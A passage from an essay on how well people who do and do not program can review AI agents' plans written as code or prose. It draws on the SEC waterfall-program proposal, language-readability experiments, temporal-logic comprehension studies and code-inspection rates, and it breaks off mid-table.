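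Bubb also disputed the need for the rule in a report that Cheng attached to the record of the Intex meeting. Issuers already had to publish the payment rules, and specialist companies turned them into software that many customers could use. The SEC's supporters could answer that small investors might not be able to afford that software, and that a free official version would give everyone the same starting point.

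Bubb had a stronger point about the crisis itself. In 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers correctly predicted that risky mortgage securities would suffer heavy losses if house prices fell, but they gave this scenario a probability of only 5%. Even a perfect waterfall program would have left them falsely reassured, because running a program only shows what follows from the user's assumptions. An agent's code plan tested on unrealistic data can mislead a reviewer in the same way.

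### When the program and the prose disagree

Asset-backed securities already had two prose versions of the waterfall, one in the contract and one in the prospectus. The program would have added a third version, in code, and investors in the American Securitization Forum worried that it might not match the others.

Suppose that, for the 5% rule, the contract counts losses after the sale of repossessed homes, while the programmer counted them before. Losses are 6% by the programmer's count and 4% by the contract's. With $70 to distribute, an investor who runs the program will expect class A to receive $60, but the trustee, who pays out the money, follows the contract and pays class A $42.

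The SEC said that the program and the description in the prospectus would both have to be accurate, and that getting one right wouldn't make up for errors in the other. This gives the issuer a good reason to check both, but it doesn't determine who should get the disputed $18. The investors wanted the payments to follow the rules they had relied on when buying.

The RMA Securitization Risk Roundtable called the program the authoritative public description and argued that any additional version "would only introduce ambiguity". But it also asked the SEC to develop a test for whether a program accurately reflected the security, which requires a separate statement of the rules to compare the program with. If the program were the only authority, a typing error in it would be a term of the deal rather than a mistake.

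The trustee acts on the prose contract, and the program only models what the trustee will do. When an agent submits a code plan, however, the computer runs the program, and the summary only describes it. A company can rule that the summary takes precedence if the two disagree, but that won't restore accounts the program has already erased.

A company should therefore settle the question before running any code. It could adapt the SEC's rule by making each approval cover the program and its summary together, and by treating any disagreement between them as a fault, even when the code does something sensible. If someone finds a disagreement only after the run, the summary is still useful evidence of what the reviewer thought they were approving.

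### What became of the proposal

In 2011 the SEC dropped the program from its revised package of reforms and said it planned to propose it again separately. When the SEC (2014) adopted its final rules, it listed the program among several proposals that it was "not adopting at this time" and that "remain outstanding". It gave no reasons in that list, and it did not announce a finding that prose was clearer than code. The law firm Cadwalader's memo *At Long Last—SEC Adopts Final Regulation AB II* described the program as one of the most controversial parts of the package, so opposition probably contributed to the decision. Concern about cost may have contributed too, because a court had struck down another SEC rule in 2011 over its economic analysis, and the agency had since told its staff to justify new rules more carefully. The final rules did require machine-readable data on individual loans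 for several types of security, including those backed by mortgages and car loans.

The proposal is a better precedent for reviewing agents' plans by running code than by reading it. Investors wanted to change the default rate and see how the payments changed, which they could do without understanding every line. Many investors expected to keep using vendors' models, and the vendors thought that they, not investors, would work directly with the issuers' code. Neither group tested whether readers found more mistakes in code than in prose.

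The investors who commented also had far more help than most people who approve an agent's plan. American Banker noted that they were mostly very large institutions and that few mentioned the choice of Python. Intex warned that Python could be much harder for smaller investors with no technical staff, who are more like a manager who has to approve a code plan alone.

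## Giving a code plan to reviewers who do not program

A manager who has never programmed can still understand some of the ten-line account plan, because `send_warning`, `delete_account` and the line that begins `for account in` are close to English. Rein, Taeumel and Hirschfeld ran the most direct test of how much such readers understand, giving 31 people one set of rules in English and another in code (*Towards Empirical Evidence on the Comprehensibility of Natural Language versus Programming Language*, 2019).

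### The same kind of rules in English and in Smalltalk

The code was in Smalltalk, a language whose statements follow roughly the order of an English sentence, with a subject, a verb and then the details. The researchers' own example translates "Every Friday, the postman delivers some mail to my address":

```smalltalk
Date today dayOfWeek = #Friday
    ifTrue: [aPostman delivers: someMail to: myAddress]
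```

Most people could guess the gist, but the code checks whether today is Friday only once, when it runs. Nothing in it corresponds to "every", so another part of the program would have to run it each day. Someone who has just read the English sentence will probably not notice that this is missing.

The experiment used two business processes. One was conference registration, with rules about waiting lists and invitation codes, and the other was an online bookshop's checkout, with rules about shipping and delivery times. Rein and colleagues wrote each process in English, translated it into Smalltalk, and then revised the English so that the two versions matched. They aimed for about ten rules per process, in fewer than 500 words of English or 300 lines of code.

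They also made the code as easy to read as they could. They chose descriptive names, coloured them to help readers look them up, and avoided explicit loops. They broke a Smalltalk naming convention that had confused people in pilot runs. They wrote the English just as carefully, with an overview at the start, one step per paragraph and no synonyms. So the experiment compared explicit code with explicit prose, which is a harder test for code than comparing it with a vague sentence like the one-line account plan.

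The 31 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and all had a US bachelor's degree. Twenty-six had never written any code, and the other five reported having written between 5 and 1,000 lines. Each person read one process in English and the other in Smalltalk, and answered ten questions about each while able to look at the document. Some questions were about facts in the document, and others were about what could happen next in a given situation, which is closer to a reviewer's job. None were about whether the process contained a fault.

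On average, participants answered 1.42 fewer questions correctly from the code than from the English (standard deviation 1.75, p below 0.001). Those figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.1 answers. The gap varied a lot between people, and at least two did better on the code. Most participants could answer several questions from the Smalltalk code, so they understood some of it.

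Whether a reviewer can tolerate a loss of one or two answers in ten depends on which answers are lost, because someone who understands nine rules will still approve a bad plan if the fault is in the tenth.

### What confused the readers

After each set of questions, participants described what they had found difficult. Several complaints about the code concerned definitions that were far from where the reader needed them. One person couldn't tell whether people attending the main conference counted towards a limit of 100 workshop places. The relevant line compared `numberOfWorkshopParticipants` with `limitOfWorkshopParticipants`, and the code that defined both was in another part of the document. Although the names are in plain English, a reader can't tell from them who counts as a workshop participant.

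Other complaints were about technical terms. One participant couldn't interpret a line because of `notNil`, which means that something has a value, and others were unsure of it too. Another didn't know what the hash sign in `#registered` meant. A reader can safely ignore the hash sign, which only marks the word as a label, but one who skips `notNil` misses a condition. The account plan has the same problem with `is None`, which is the only sign in the program that it will delete Chloe's day-old account.

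Some participants also had trouble with the English and had to break the paragraphs down line by line. Some would have preferred bullet points, and one suggested a flowchart for sorting people step by step by whether they were local, had an invitation code, and so on. Participants made these comments after answering the questions, and Rein and colleagues didn't analyse them rigorously, so they are more useful as hints for writing plans than as explanations of the scores.

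The experiment has other weaknesses. The researchers expected people to spend one to two hours on it, but most took between 24 and 39 minutes, so the scores may partly reflect how fast people can find a fact by skimming. The result is therefore less informative about careful readers, though perhaps more informative about a manager with a queue of approvals. One of the two processes may also have been harder than the other, and dropouts left the four groups with between five and nine people each. Participants received guidance on navigating a code document but were not taught what code means.

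Rein and colleagues call their result preliminary, but they conclude that source code in its present textual form shouldn't be relied on for communication between programmers and other experts. That conclusion is broad for a study of one language and two processes. The data give good support to the narrower finding that untrained readers did worse with code, even when its writers had tried hard to help them. This is enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants managers to approve plans in code.

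### COBOL and the hope of readable programs

People have long hoped that managers could read programs. In 1959, a group from computer manufacturers, industry and the US government began designing COBOL, a business data processing language that uses English verbs and ends its sentences with full stops. Jean Sammet, one of the designers, recalled that they expected novices to write it and management to read it. In her history, excerpted in XPUB's *Materials*, she added that "we never provided any criteria or tests for readability".

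The central rule of the account plan could look like this in COBOL:

```cobol
IF LAST-LOGIN-DATE IS LESS THAN CUTOFF-DATE
    PERFORM SEND-WARNING
    PERFORM DELETE-ACCOUNT.
```

This is easier for a newcomer than the Python. Now suppose that the programmer types one more full stop:

```cobol
IF LAST-LOGIN-DATE IS LESS THAN CUTOFF-DATE
    PERFORM SEND-WARNING.
    PERFORM DELETE-ACCOUNT.
```

The first full stop ends the `IF`, so the condition now applies only to the warning. If the program runs these lines for each account, it will delete every customer. The indentation still makes the deletion look conditional, but COBOL ignores indentation. To someone reading it as English, the second version looks tidier than the first.

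Shneiderman, a computer scientist who had spoken to 30 or 40 academics and data processing professionals about COBOL, described this weakness in *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science* (1985). He wrote that even programmers often missed the full stop. He also found that `PERFORM` made programs tricky to study, because it gives only the name of a block of code and the reader has to hunt for the block itself. Participants in the Smalltalk experiment had the same difficulty with definitions elsewhere in the document.

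Shneiderman thought the designers had worked on the wrong half of the problem. English wording helps with syntax, the words and punctuation of a language, but he thought that semantics, what the statements actually do, was at least as hard. This was his judgement, not an experimental result, but the extra full stop illustrates it. Every word in the faulty version is familiar, yet the reader still needs to know a rule of COBOL to see what will happen.

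COBOL did succeed as a language for programmers. Shneiderman counted readability among its contributions, and China and Goodwin (2024), writing for IBM, report that many governments and companies still run it. O'Reilly's *On COBOL* describes state governments and banks calling for COBOL programmers about every five years. A shortage of people to maintain old programs doesn't prove that managers can't read them, but these organisations still depend on specialists after six decades of English-like wording.

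### Which words and symbols help beginners

In *An Empirical Investigation into Programming Language Syntax*, Stefik and Siebert (2013) ran the kind of tests that COBOL's designers had left out half a century earlier. In two surveys, students rated from 0 to 10 how intuitive they found various pieces of code. In two experiments, people who had never programmed tried to write short programs.

The first survey covered single words and symbols, and 82 of its 166 participants had no programming experience. These non-programmers rated "repeat" 6.9 as a word for repeating an action. The three words most languages use, `foreach`, `while` and `for`, scored lowest of all the options, at 3.0, 2.4 and 2.1. For dealing with an error, they rated "error" 6.9 and `except` only 3.5. So the account plan uses unpopular words for both its loop and the line that hides a failed email.

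English words can also bring their ambiguity into code. Non-programmers rated "x or y" 6.3 as a way to say that at least one of two things is true, and 6.2 as a way to say that exactly one is. In most programming languages, `or` has only the first meaning. If a plan sends a refund when a parcel arrived late *or* damaged, a reader with the second meaning in mind would expect no refund for a parcel that was both.

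In the second survey, participants rated longer pieces of code in nine languages. Non-programmers rated Smalltalk 4.6, level with PHP and above only Perl. This complicates the Smalltalk experiment, because the language didn't seem especially intuitive to beginners even though its grammar resembles English. The gap between English and code might have been smaller with a different language, or larger if Rein and colleagues hadn't polished their code far more than most programmers would. The survey ratings are also limited evidence, since someone's opinion of a fragment is a poor guide to how well they will understand a whole process.

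For the main experiment, Stefik and Siebert recruited 72 students who had never programmed and randomly assigned each to one of six languages. One of these, Randomo, was a sort of placebo, with randomly chosen characters in place of most keywords. Participants received sample programs but no explanation of what each line did. They had six minutes for each of six small tasks and could use the samples only during the first three. The researchers then scored each person on the share of the program's elements they got right.

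| Language | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| Ruby | 56% |
| Python | 53% |
| Quorum | 51% |
| Perl | 43% |
| Java | 40% |
| Randomo | 34% |

Ruby, Python and Quorum did significantly better than the placebo. Perl and Java, which use a traditional style with many brackets and semicolons, did not. An earlier experiment with 18 people had similar results, with scores of 63% for Quorum, 43% for Perl and 34% for Randomo. Stefik and Siebert created Quorum and used their surveys to design it, so they had an interest in its success. But it came third in the larger experiment, and they published a list of its faults.

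Some single symbols made a large difference. Quorum tests equality with one equals sign, and 67% of its participants got this right. Four of the other languages use `==`, and only one of the 48 students using them got it right. Participants also got Quorum's `repeat` right much more often than Ruby's `for` (58% against 18%). However, adding English words didn't reliably help. Participants often misplaced Quorum's `then` and `end`, and struggled with `in` in Ruby's loops.

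These experiments measured writing, which is harder than reading. A reviewer who couldn't have written `==` may still guess its meaning correctly. So a company can't use the scores to estimate how much of a Python plan its managers will understand. The scores are more useful for choosing a language. For people who don't program but must review code, Python is a safer choice than Java, and probably safer than JavaScript, which Claude Code uses for its workflows. Stefik and Siebert didn't test JavaScript, but its loops and conditions look much like Java's.

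A company could go further and have the agent write with its reviewers in mind:

```python
for account in all_customer_accounts():
    if login_date_is_blank(account) or last_login_over_a_year_ago(account):
        warn_owner_if_email_works(account)
        delete_account_permanently(account)
```

This version removes `None`, `try`, `except` and `pass`, and a manager could probably spot the problem with blank dates. But it moves more of the plan into functions that the manager can't see, like the existing `delete_account`, so a programmer would have to check that `last_login_over_a_year_ago` tests for a year and not ninety days.

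### Could reviewers learn to read code?

One reply is that overseers should learn to read code. Rein and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment may be too pessimistic because it tested people with almost no training, while experts who regularly deal with programmers might soon become proficient. They also cite the observation, from work on end-user programming, that people with no technical background happily use formal notations such as knitting patterns and sports statistics. But these notations are narrow, and their users already know the activity they describe.

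Stefik and Siebert's smaller experiment gives a little evidence about how fast beginners improve. Average accuracy across the three languages rose from 41% on the first task to 55% on the sixth, in a session of about two hours without any teaching, even though participants had to do the last three tasks without the sample programs. But the tasks covered different things, so the last may have been easier than the first. The improvement also didn't clearly depend on the language, and one of the three was Randomo, so some of it may have come from getting used to the test. At 55%, participants were still far from accurate enough to approve a plan.

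The account plan itself gives an idea of what a course would have to cover. A reader would need to know about loops, conditions, function calls, dots, `None`, and the use of `<` between dates to mean "earlier than". They would also need to know that `pass` means "do nothing", when it could easily suggest that the email had passed some check. That is a short list, and a manager who reviews the same kind of plan every week could plausibly learn it. The harder part is learning rules that have no visible sign in the text. Consider this database query, from a plan to delete customers in France or Spain who have been inactive since June 2025:

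```sql
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE country = 'France' OR country = 'Spain'
  AND last_login < '2025-06-01';
```

SQL, the usual language for database queries, reads almost like English, and someone could learn all the words in `DELETE FROM customers WHERE active = FALSE AND country = 'Spain' OR country = 'France'` in minutes. But SQL applies `AND` before `OR`, so this query deletes the inactive customers in Spain and every customer in France, active or not. Brackets around the two country conditions would limit it to inactive customers in either country. A reviewer who has learnt the words but not this rule will approve the query with confidence, and may be worse off than one with no training, who may ask for help.

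Training for reviewers should therefore include practice on faulty plans and end with a test on what a program will do to particular customers. A trainee who can explain what `OR` means hasn't yet shown that they would keep the French accounts from being deleted. The practice programs should also resemble the ones reviewers will see on the job. Learning to check short deletion queries is manageable, but the skill may be of little use when the agent submits a program that calls three outside services and retries after errors.

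Programmers are poor judges of how much training others need. In Stefik and Siebert's second survey, participants rated C++ code about half a point higher for each year of experience with the language. Stefik and Siebert warn experienced people to check their assumptions before calling a design intuitive. The engineer who sets up an agent often also chooses the form of its plans, and is likely to think a plan is obvious when the intended reviewer can't follow it.

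### What a non-programmer can approve from code alone

Neither set of experiments asked people to approve anything. Still, the difficulties that they recorded suggest where a non-programmer's approval of the original account plan would mean something:

| What the manager has to confirm | Can a non-programmer tell from the code? |
|---|---|
| The limit is 365 days | Yes, the number is there to read |
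| The program tries to warn owners before it deletes their accounts | Probably, because the two steps have clear names and appear in order |
| Owners have time to respond | Only by noticing that a waiting period is missing |
| New accounts with blank login dates are safe | Only with some knowledge of `None` |
| A failed warning stops the deletion | Unlikely, because the answer depends on `except` and `pass` |
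| The company can restore a deleted account | No, and a programmer would need the library's code too |

A team can reasonably ask a non-programmer to check amounts, dates, names of recipients and the order of a few clearly named steps. The manager often knows these things better than any programmer, such as whether 365 days is the right limit for this business. The team can also ask reviewers to list every word they don't understand, and treat each one as an open question. If the participant who was baffled by `notNil` had been reviewing a real plan for approval, saying so would have been the most useful part of the review.

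Nobody should ask a manager who does not program to confirm that the conditions pick out the right cases, that errors lead to safe results, or that the program does nothing else, because the manager's signature would show only that they had seen the code. Someone who reads the programming language has to check those claims and follow the function calls. A company without such a person can limit managers to approving code plans whose effects it already knows how to reverse.

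## Reading a formal plan for faults

A reviewer who reads Python knows what `is None` means, but may still not notice that the account plan will delete Chloe's account. The most direct evidence on how well readers who know the notation find faults comes from research on robots, where reviewers often have to judge a formal specification, a set of rules in a notation with exact definitions. The specification limits what the robot may do, and the robot's software chooses a route within those limits.

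### Judging the rules for a robot

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for rules about how measured quantities, such as a robot's position, may change over time. Its two basic operators are $G$ ("globally"), which requires a condition to hold at every moment of an interval, and $F$ ("finally"), which requires it to hold at least once.

Suppose a robot wins a game by reaching a flag in column 5, row 2 of a grid within 30 steps, and loses if it runs into a guard in column 5, row 7. Someone proposes this specification, in which $x$ is the robot's column:

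$$F_{[0,30]}(x = 5) \land G_{[0,30]}(x < 6)$$

The specification requires the robot to be in column 5 at some point in the next 30 steps and never to go further right. Neither rule restricts the robot's row, so it can obey both by heading straight for the flag and winning, or by walking into the guard and losing. A reader who understands every symbol can still picture the obvious route and approve a specification that allows the robot to lose.

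*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 people on problems of this kind. The robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home, and any opponents stood still. Each participant judged 30 specifications, each shown with a map of the starting position, and chose among three answers: valid because every route the specification allows will win, invalid because no route can satisfy it, or invalid because it allows a route that loses. Participants came from the general public and from formal methods research groups. Everyone received an explanation of the notation, practised with feedback, and earned extra money for correct answers.

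On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. However, half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could expect 50%, beating the average participant while missing every fault. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's skill.

Participants tended to judge specifications valid whether or not they were. By a large margin, they were more likely than not to judge valid specifications correctly, but also to misjudge those that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues call this tendency an affirmation bias. They suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning route, instead of considering every route the rules allowed. They also point to older psychological research in which people took longer to process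 negative statements than positive ones.

A random guesser would also get two-thirds of the losing specifications wrong, so the evidence of bias comes from the contrast with the valid ones. Participants who noticed a fault but chose the wrong kind of "invalid" were also marked wrong, although a reviewer who made that error would still have stopped the plan. Participants may therefore have recognized more specifications as invalid than they classified correctly.

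### Formulas, English and trees

Siu and colleagues showed the specifications in three forms: as a formula, as indented English, and as a decision tree. In indented English, the example would look roughly like this:

```text
At some time from step 0 to step 30:
    the robot's column equals 5
AND
At all times from step 0 to step 30:
    the robot's column is less than 6
```

Participants tended to prefer the English, and several said it helped to see what the symbols meant. But the form made no significant difference to their accuracy. That is plausible given the example, because the English version doesn't mention the guard's row either, so the reader still has to imagine where else in column 5 the robot might go.

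This result suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. A company that translates a program line by line into English may make it more pleasant to review without helping anyone find the faults. The result doesn't show that prose plans and code plans are equally good, because all three forms contained the same conditions and numbers, and none explained the purpose of the rules or described a typical route, as a prose plan might.

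The length and nesting of the specifications made no significant difference either, but all of them were short, at 17 to 49 symbols. Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more errors on the complicated ones and think that other difficulties may have hidden the effect.

Familiarity with formal methods helped, although its rank correlation with the score was only 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 13 people whom the researchers counted as familiar varied a lot. They were also very confident, about as much in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The other 49 were slightly more confident when right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. If this pattern holds for reviewers of agents' plans, asking them how sure they are will not reveal which approvals need a second look.

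In the same paper, Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable". They found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three of these cited social science research in support. None reported an experiment in which anyone other than its authors tried to interpret the specifications its method produced.

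### Asking reviewers for examples

If people approve a plan after imagining one good outcome, making them work through examples might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried this with 55 people in a similar game. The team, which again included Siu, wrote the operators as the words ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would get 50% right.

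One group only gave answers. The other two had to support theirs by drawing routes for the robot that obeyed the rules. They had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid" and one losing route before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, software checked whether the routes obeyed the rules.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
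| Routes without checking | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing routes roughly doubled the time, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. The groups were small, so the experiment does not settle whether the exercise helps. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the true effect of checked routes, compared with the first group, could be anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. Hurley and colleagues point out that the average of 65% across all groups would in any case be too low for most uses of an autonomous system.

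One losing route that obeys the rules proves that a specification is faulty, but even after three winning routes, a fourth could still lose. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing routes may have led people to focus on only some of the possibilities.

Some participants also reached the right answer for a bad reason. In the group without software checks, 34% of the routes broke the rules. When a specification was faulty, people who correctly called it invalid were less likely to have drawn a route that obeyed the rules than people who wrongly called it valid. So some of them rejected a bad specification because of a loss that it prevented. A reviewer who made the same mistake would send the plan back with the wrong complaint, and the agent might change a part that was sound. Anyone who rejects a plan should name a case in which it goes wrong, and someone should confirm that the plan handles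 that case the way the reviewer thinks it does.

Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so they did not reproduce the affirmation bias. The new procedure may have weakened it, because two of the groups had to draw more routes to answer "valid" than to answer "invalid". Having only two possible answers may also have affected the result. The bias is a serious possibility worth testing for in any new setting, but one experiment with a clear effect and one without can't establish how strong it usually is.

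One participant described a promising way to look for faults: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot still couldn't get caught, the participant then checked whether it could fail to reach its goal in time. A reviewer could read the account plan the same way, by looking for the most valuable customer the program could delete without breaking any of its own conditions. Eve, who uses the phone app every day, would be a good candidate.

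### What trained readers get wrong

Most people in the robot experiments had little or no background in logic. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied people who did. Their study used linear temporal logic (LTL), a related notation that describes the order of events in steps. Two members of the team had attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake when introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the notation, noticed it.

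The participants were students who had just studied LTL in an applied logic course and 29 researchers with some experience of it. They translated short formulas into English and English statements into formulas. The table shows how many of their translations were wrong.

| Direction | 57 students (2021) | 29 researchers (2021) | 11 students (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
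| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Reading formulas was easier than writing them, which is encouraging for reviewers. But even the researchers misread about one formula in seven, and the formulas were far shorter than a realistic plan. The questions were also chosen from those that had caused trouble in an earlier round, so the error rates may overstate how often people go wrong in ordinary use.

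Many of the errors involved the word "until". In LTL, "$x$ until $y$" means that $x$ holds up to the moment $y$ happens, and that $y$ does happen at some point. Nine of the 11 students in the last round missed the requirement that $y$ happen. For example, if an owner never replies, the rule "the account stays open until the owner confirms the closure" means in everyday English that the account stays open forever, but in LTL the rule has been broken, so software that enforced it would have to treat silence as an error. Some participants made a different mistake and assumed that $x$ must stop when $y$ begins.

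Another common error was to read "always" into a formula that didn't contain it. One question used a formula meaning that if a red light is on now, it will be on again three steps later. Several people took it to apply whenever the light was on. The same error could matter in a plan with the rule "if the account is under investigation, do not delete it". Without an explicit "always", LTL applies this rule only at the first step, so it doesn't protect the account if an investigation opens an hour later. A Python `if` statement can be misread in a similar way. It checks its condition when the program reaches that line, and doesn't check again unless other code makes it run again.

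Greenman and colleagues also asked participants whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that these participants did better overall than the people in the robot experiment but, like them, had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula than with sequences that satisfied it. This is some further evidence for an affirmation bias, from people with training.

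Experience seems to help more than a short course. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter's studies of Z, an older specification language, found that years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than type of training did. Even trained computer scientists sometimes fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when the formulas mentioned real things. Siu and colleagues also describe a study of Z by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, in which students in a specification class interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. The students were weakest when the text left something out, which is the kind of problem a reviewer most needs to catch.

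### How programmers used prose and diagrams

Programmers more often need to understand programs from descriptions than to read logic. Around 1980, researchers at General Electric compared nine forms of description in experiments for the US Navy. Each form combined one of three notations (English prose, flowchart symbols, or program design language, which is terse English laid out like a program) with one of three layouts (a plain sequence, a branching chart or a hierarchy). *Representation of Information in Software Documentation* (Boehm-Davis, 1983) summarises the results.

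In the first experiment, by Sheppard, Kruesi and Curtis, 72 professional programmers answered questions about three programs using only the descriptions. They traced which steps a program would take more quickly with the design language and the symbols than with prose. But when they had to work out what values a program would produce from a given input, neither the notation nor the layout made a significant difference. Different questions favoured different forms. The question about inputs and results is the closest to a reviewer's, since a manager needs to know what will happen to a customer like Chloe more than which line will make it happen.

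Programmers did clearly worse with prose when they had to use it to write or correct code. In one experiment, 36 programmers filled in roughly fifteen missing lines for each program. In another, 36 used correct descriptions to find and fix three deliberate errors in each program.

| Notation | Time to write the missing code | Errors in that code | Time to find and fix the deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
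| English prose | 29.7 minutes | 2.4 | 18.7 minutes |
| Program design language | 20.5 minutes | 0.8 | 14.5 minutes |
| Flowchart symbols | 23.9 minutes | 1.4 | 14.2 minutes |

Boehm-Davis thought the design language did well because it was closest to code and so needed the least translation. The prose described each variable in words, while the other descriptions used the variable names from the program. In a later experiment that supported her explanation, 24 programmers wrote code fastest when the design language resembled the programming language they had to use, whether that was FORTRAN or a much lower-level language.

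This explanation limits what the results mean for agents' plans. An engineer who checks a code plan against an approved description has a task much like the one in the third column, so a description that uses the program's own names should save time. A manager who wants to know which customers will lose their accounts has to translate from the program to the business, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a code-like description would help with that.

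The last experiment in the series is also a reason to be careful about reviewers' preferences. When 72 programmers modified programs that ran several processes at once, 71% chose the design language as the easiest form to use, but they worked faster with a diagram of the resources that the processes shared. Most had used a design language before, which may explain the preference. In the STL experiment, the participants who preferred indented English were no more accurate with it.

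### A description of the data

*Control Flow and Data Structure Documentation* (Shneiderman, 1982) reports two small experiments by students of Shneiderman, the computer scientist who criticised COBOL's designers. The experiments compared different information about the same program, 223 lines of Pascal that managed five lists of items. The participants were programming students who had the full code in front of them.

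In the first experiment, all 51 students whose answers counted had a list of the program's commands. One group also received a page and a half of pseudocode, and another received a diagram of the program's data, which showed four tables and how they were related. Out of 15 comprehension questions, the students with the diagram answered 8.5 correctly, those with pseudocode 6.1, and those with only the commands 5.1. The diagram improved scores significantly but the pseudocode did not, perhaps because it mostly repeated what the students could already find in the code.

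Unlike the pseudocode, the diagram was a picture, and it described data instead of steps. A second experiment with 32 students tested these two differences separately. On a 14-question test, students given information about the data scored 8.4 with a diagram and 7.8 with a written description. Those given information about the steps scored 3.9 with flowcharts and 4.5 with pseudocode. Scores depended significantly on the content, but not on whether it came in words or pictures.

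For the account plan, the equivalent would be a short note on the one piece of data that decides who loses an account:

> `last_login` is the last time the customer entered a password. It is blank if they have never done so. Opening the phone app does not change it.

A reader of this note is much more likely to realise that Chloe and Eve are in danger. The ten lines of Python don't contain the fact about the phone app, so a line-by-line explanation of them wouldn't supply it. An agent should therefore describe the data its plan depends on as well as the steps, and the people who maintain the database should confirm that the description is right.

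Henry Ledgard, who edited the article, objected that a better-written program with clearer names wouldn't have needed the diagram. That may be true of the Pascal program, whose names included `STATUS` and `TOTAL`. The objection is less convincing for `last_login`, a clear name that still leaves out how the phone app behaves. Shneiderman suggested keeping such notes to about a tenth of the length of the code and using the vocabulary of the problem as much as possible. He called this a crude rule of thumb, and it can't apply to a ten-line program.

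### From logic to Python

None of these experiments asked people to approve a Python program. The most obvious difference from STL is that a program specifies a procedure, so a reviewer can take one customer, follow the lines in order and arrive at a definite result. An STL specification allows many different routes from the same starting position, and the reader has to judge them all.

But approving a code plan also means approving it for every case. A reviewer who follows Ana and Ben through the account plan will see that she keeps her account and he loses his, as intended. Approving the plan after only those two checks would be the same mistake as approving a robot's rules after finding one winning route. To find the fault, the reviewer has to think of someone whose login date is blank or misleading.

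Python's greatest advantage over a formula is probably that it can be run. But software can also produce example behaviours from a logical specification. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), a paper on writing dangerous driving situations in STL, describes a tool that does this so that users can see where a formula differs from what they meant. The researchers found the tool useful themselves, even with backgrounds in logic, but did not test it with other users.

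The weak results from drawing routes are not strong evidence against running a plan. Hurley's participants had to invent their own examples, so they could easily miss cases they hadn't thought of. A trial run on a copy of the customer database doesn't depend on the reviewer's imagination, but the reviewer still needs a way to find the unusual cases in the results, such as a separate list of all accounts with blank dates.

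The effect of familiarity is harder to judge. Many more engineers regularly read Python than temporal logic, so they should misread fewer lines. They may still fail to notice a missing case, though, and in the STL experiment the people who knew the most about formal methods were also confident when they were wrong. Python programmers would probably do better than 45% on short plans, but these experiments don't show how much better, and reviewing a coding agent's work often involves reading far more code than any of them tested.

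The proportion of faulty plans also matters. Half of the STL specifications were invalid, and participants had no earlier experience with the system. A reviewer who has approved fifty sound plans from the same agent has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and might check it less carefully. But a reviewer who could lose a job over a deleted account may check more carefully than a volunteer who loses 67 cents for a wrong answer.

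Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that they can't just approve the only one they see. An agent could do this with the account plan by submitting two versions, one that deletes accounts with blank login dates and one that keeps them. The reviewer would have to find the difference in order to choose, and would then think about the customers whom the original plan treats badly. This works only if someone already suspects that blank dates are a problem, so it is better suited to decisions the agent knows it has made than to faults nobody has noticed.

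## Reviewing long code, and how often reviewers go by the summary

The longest specification that Siu and colleagues tested had 49 symbols, and the account plan has ten lines. An agent can just as easily write several hundred lines. A reviewer who doesn't have time to check them will probably rely on something shorter, such as the agent's summary, which is usually on the same screen.

### How long a careful review takes

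An adult reads ordinary non-fiction at roughly 240 words a minute, so a 150-word prose plan takes about 40 seconds. Reading to find faults is much slower. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) puts the best speed for inspecting documents at about one 300-word page an hour, so the same plan would take about half an hour. One source behind that figure gives a range of 0.2 to 1.8 pages an hour, or between 17 minutes and two and a half hours for the plan.

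*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) derives a code inspection rate of 100 to 200 lines an hour from two common rules, that a session should last no more than two hours and that a typical module has 200 to 400 lines. Many people go faster. At one organisation in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), developers checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour, and colleagues then inspected it at a little over 200. Inspectors in *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) averaged about 630 lines an hour, but that count included blank lines and comments, and they used checklists to focus on particular parts of the program.

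| Plan | Quick pass | Careful inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 150 words of prose | 40 seconds, at 240 words a minute | 30 minutes, at 300 words an hour |
| 40 lines of code | 3.5 minutes, at 700 lines an hour | 12 minutes, at 200 lines an hour |
| 400 lines of code | 34 minutes, at 700 lines an hour | 2 hours, at 200 lines an hour |

Reviewers can skim the prose plan much faster than even the short program, but inspecting it carefully takes longer than inspecting the short program. The comparison is rough, because a page of a design document can describe much more behaviour than 40 lines of code. But it suggests that prose seems quick to review partly because people rarely read it as critically as they read code.

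The speeds matter because faster inspectors miss more. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* gives figures from a 1991 study by Russell, and multiplying each speed by the share of lines in which inspectors found an error gives a rough number of errors found per hour:

| Lines inspected per hour | Lines in which inspectors found an error | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
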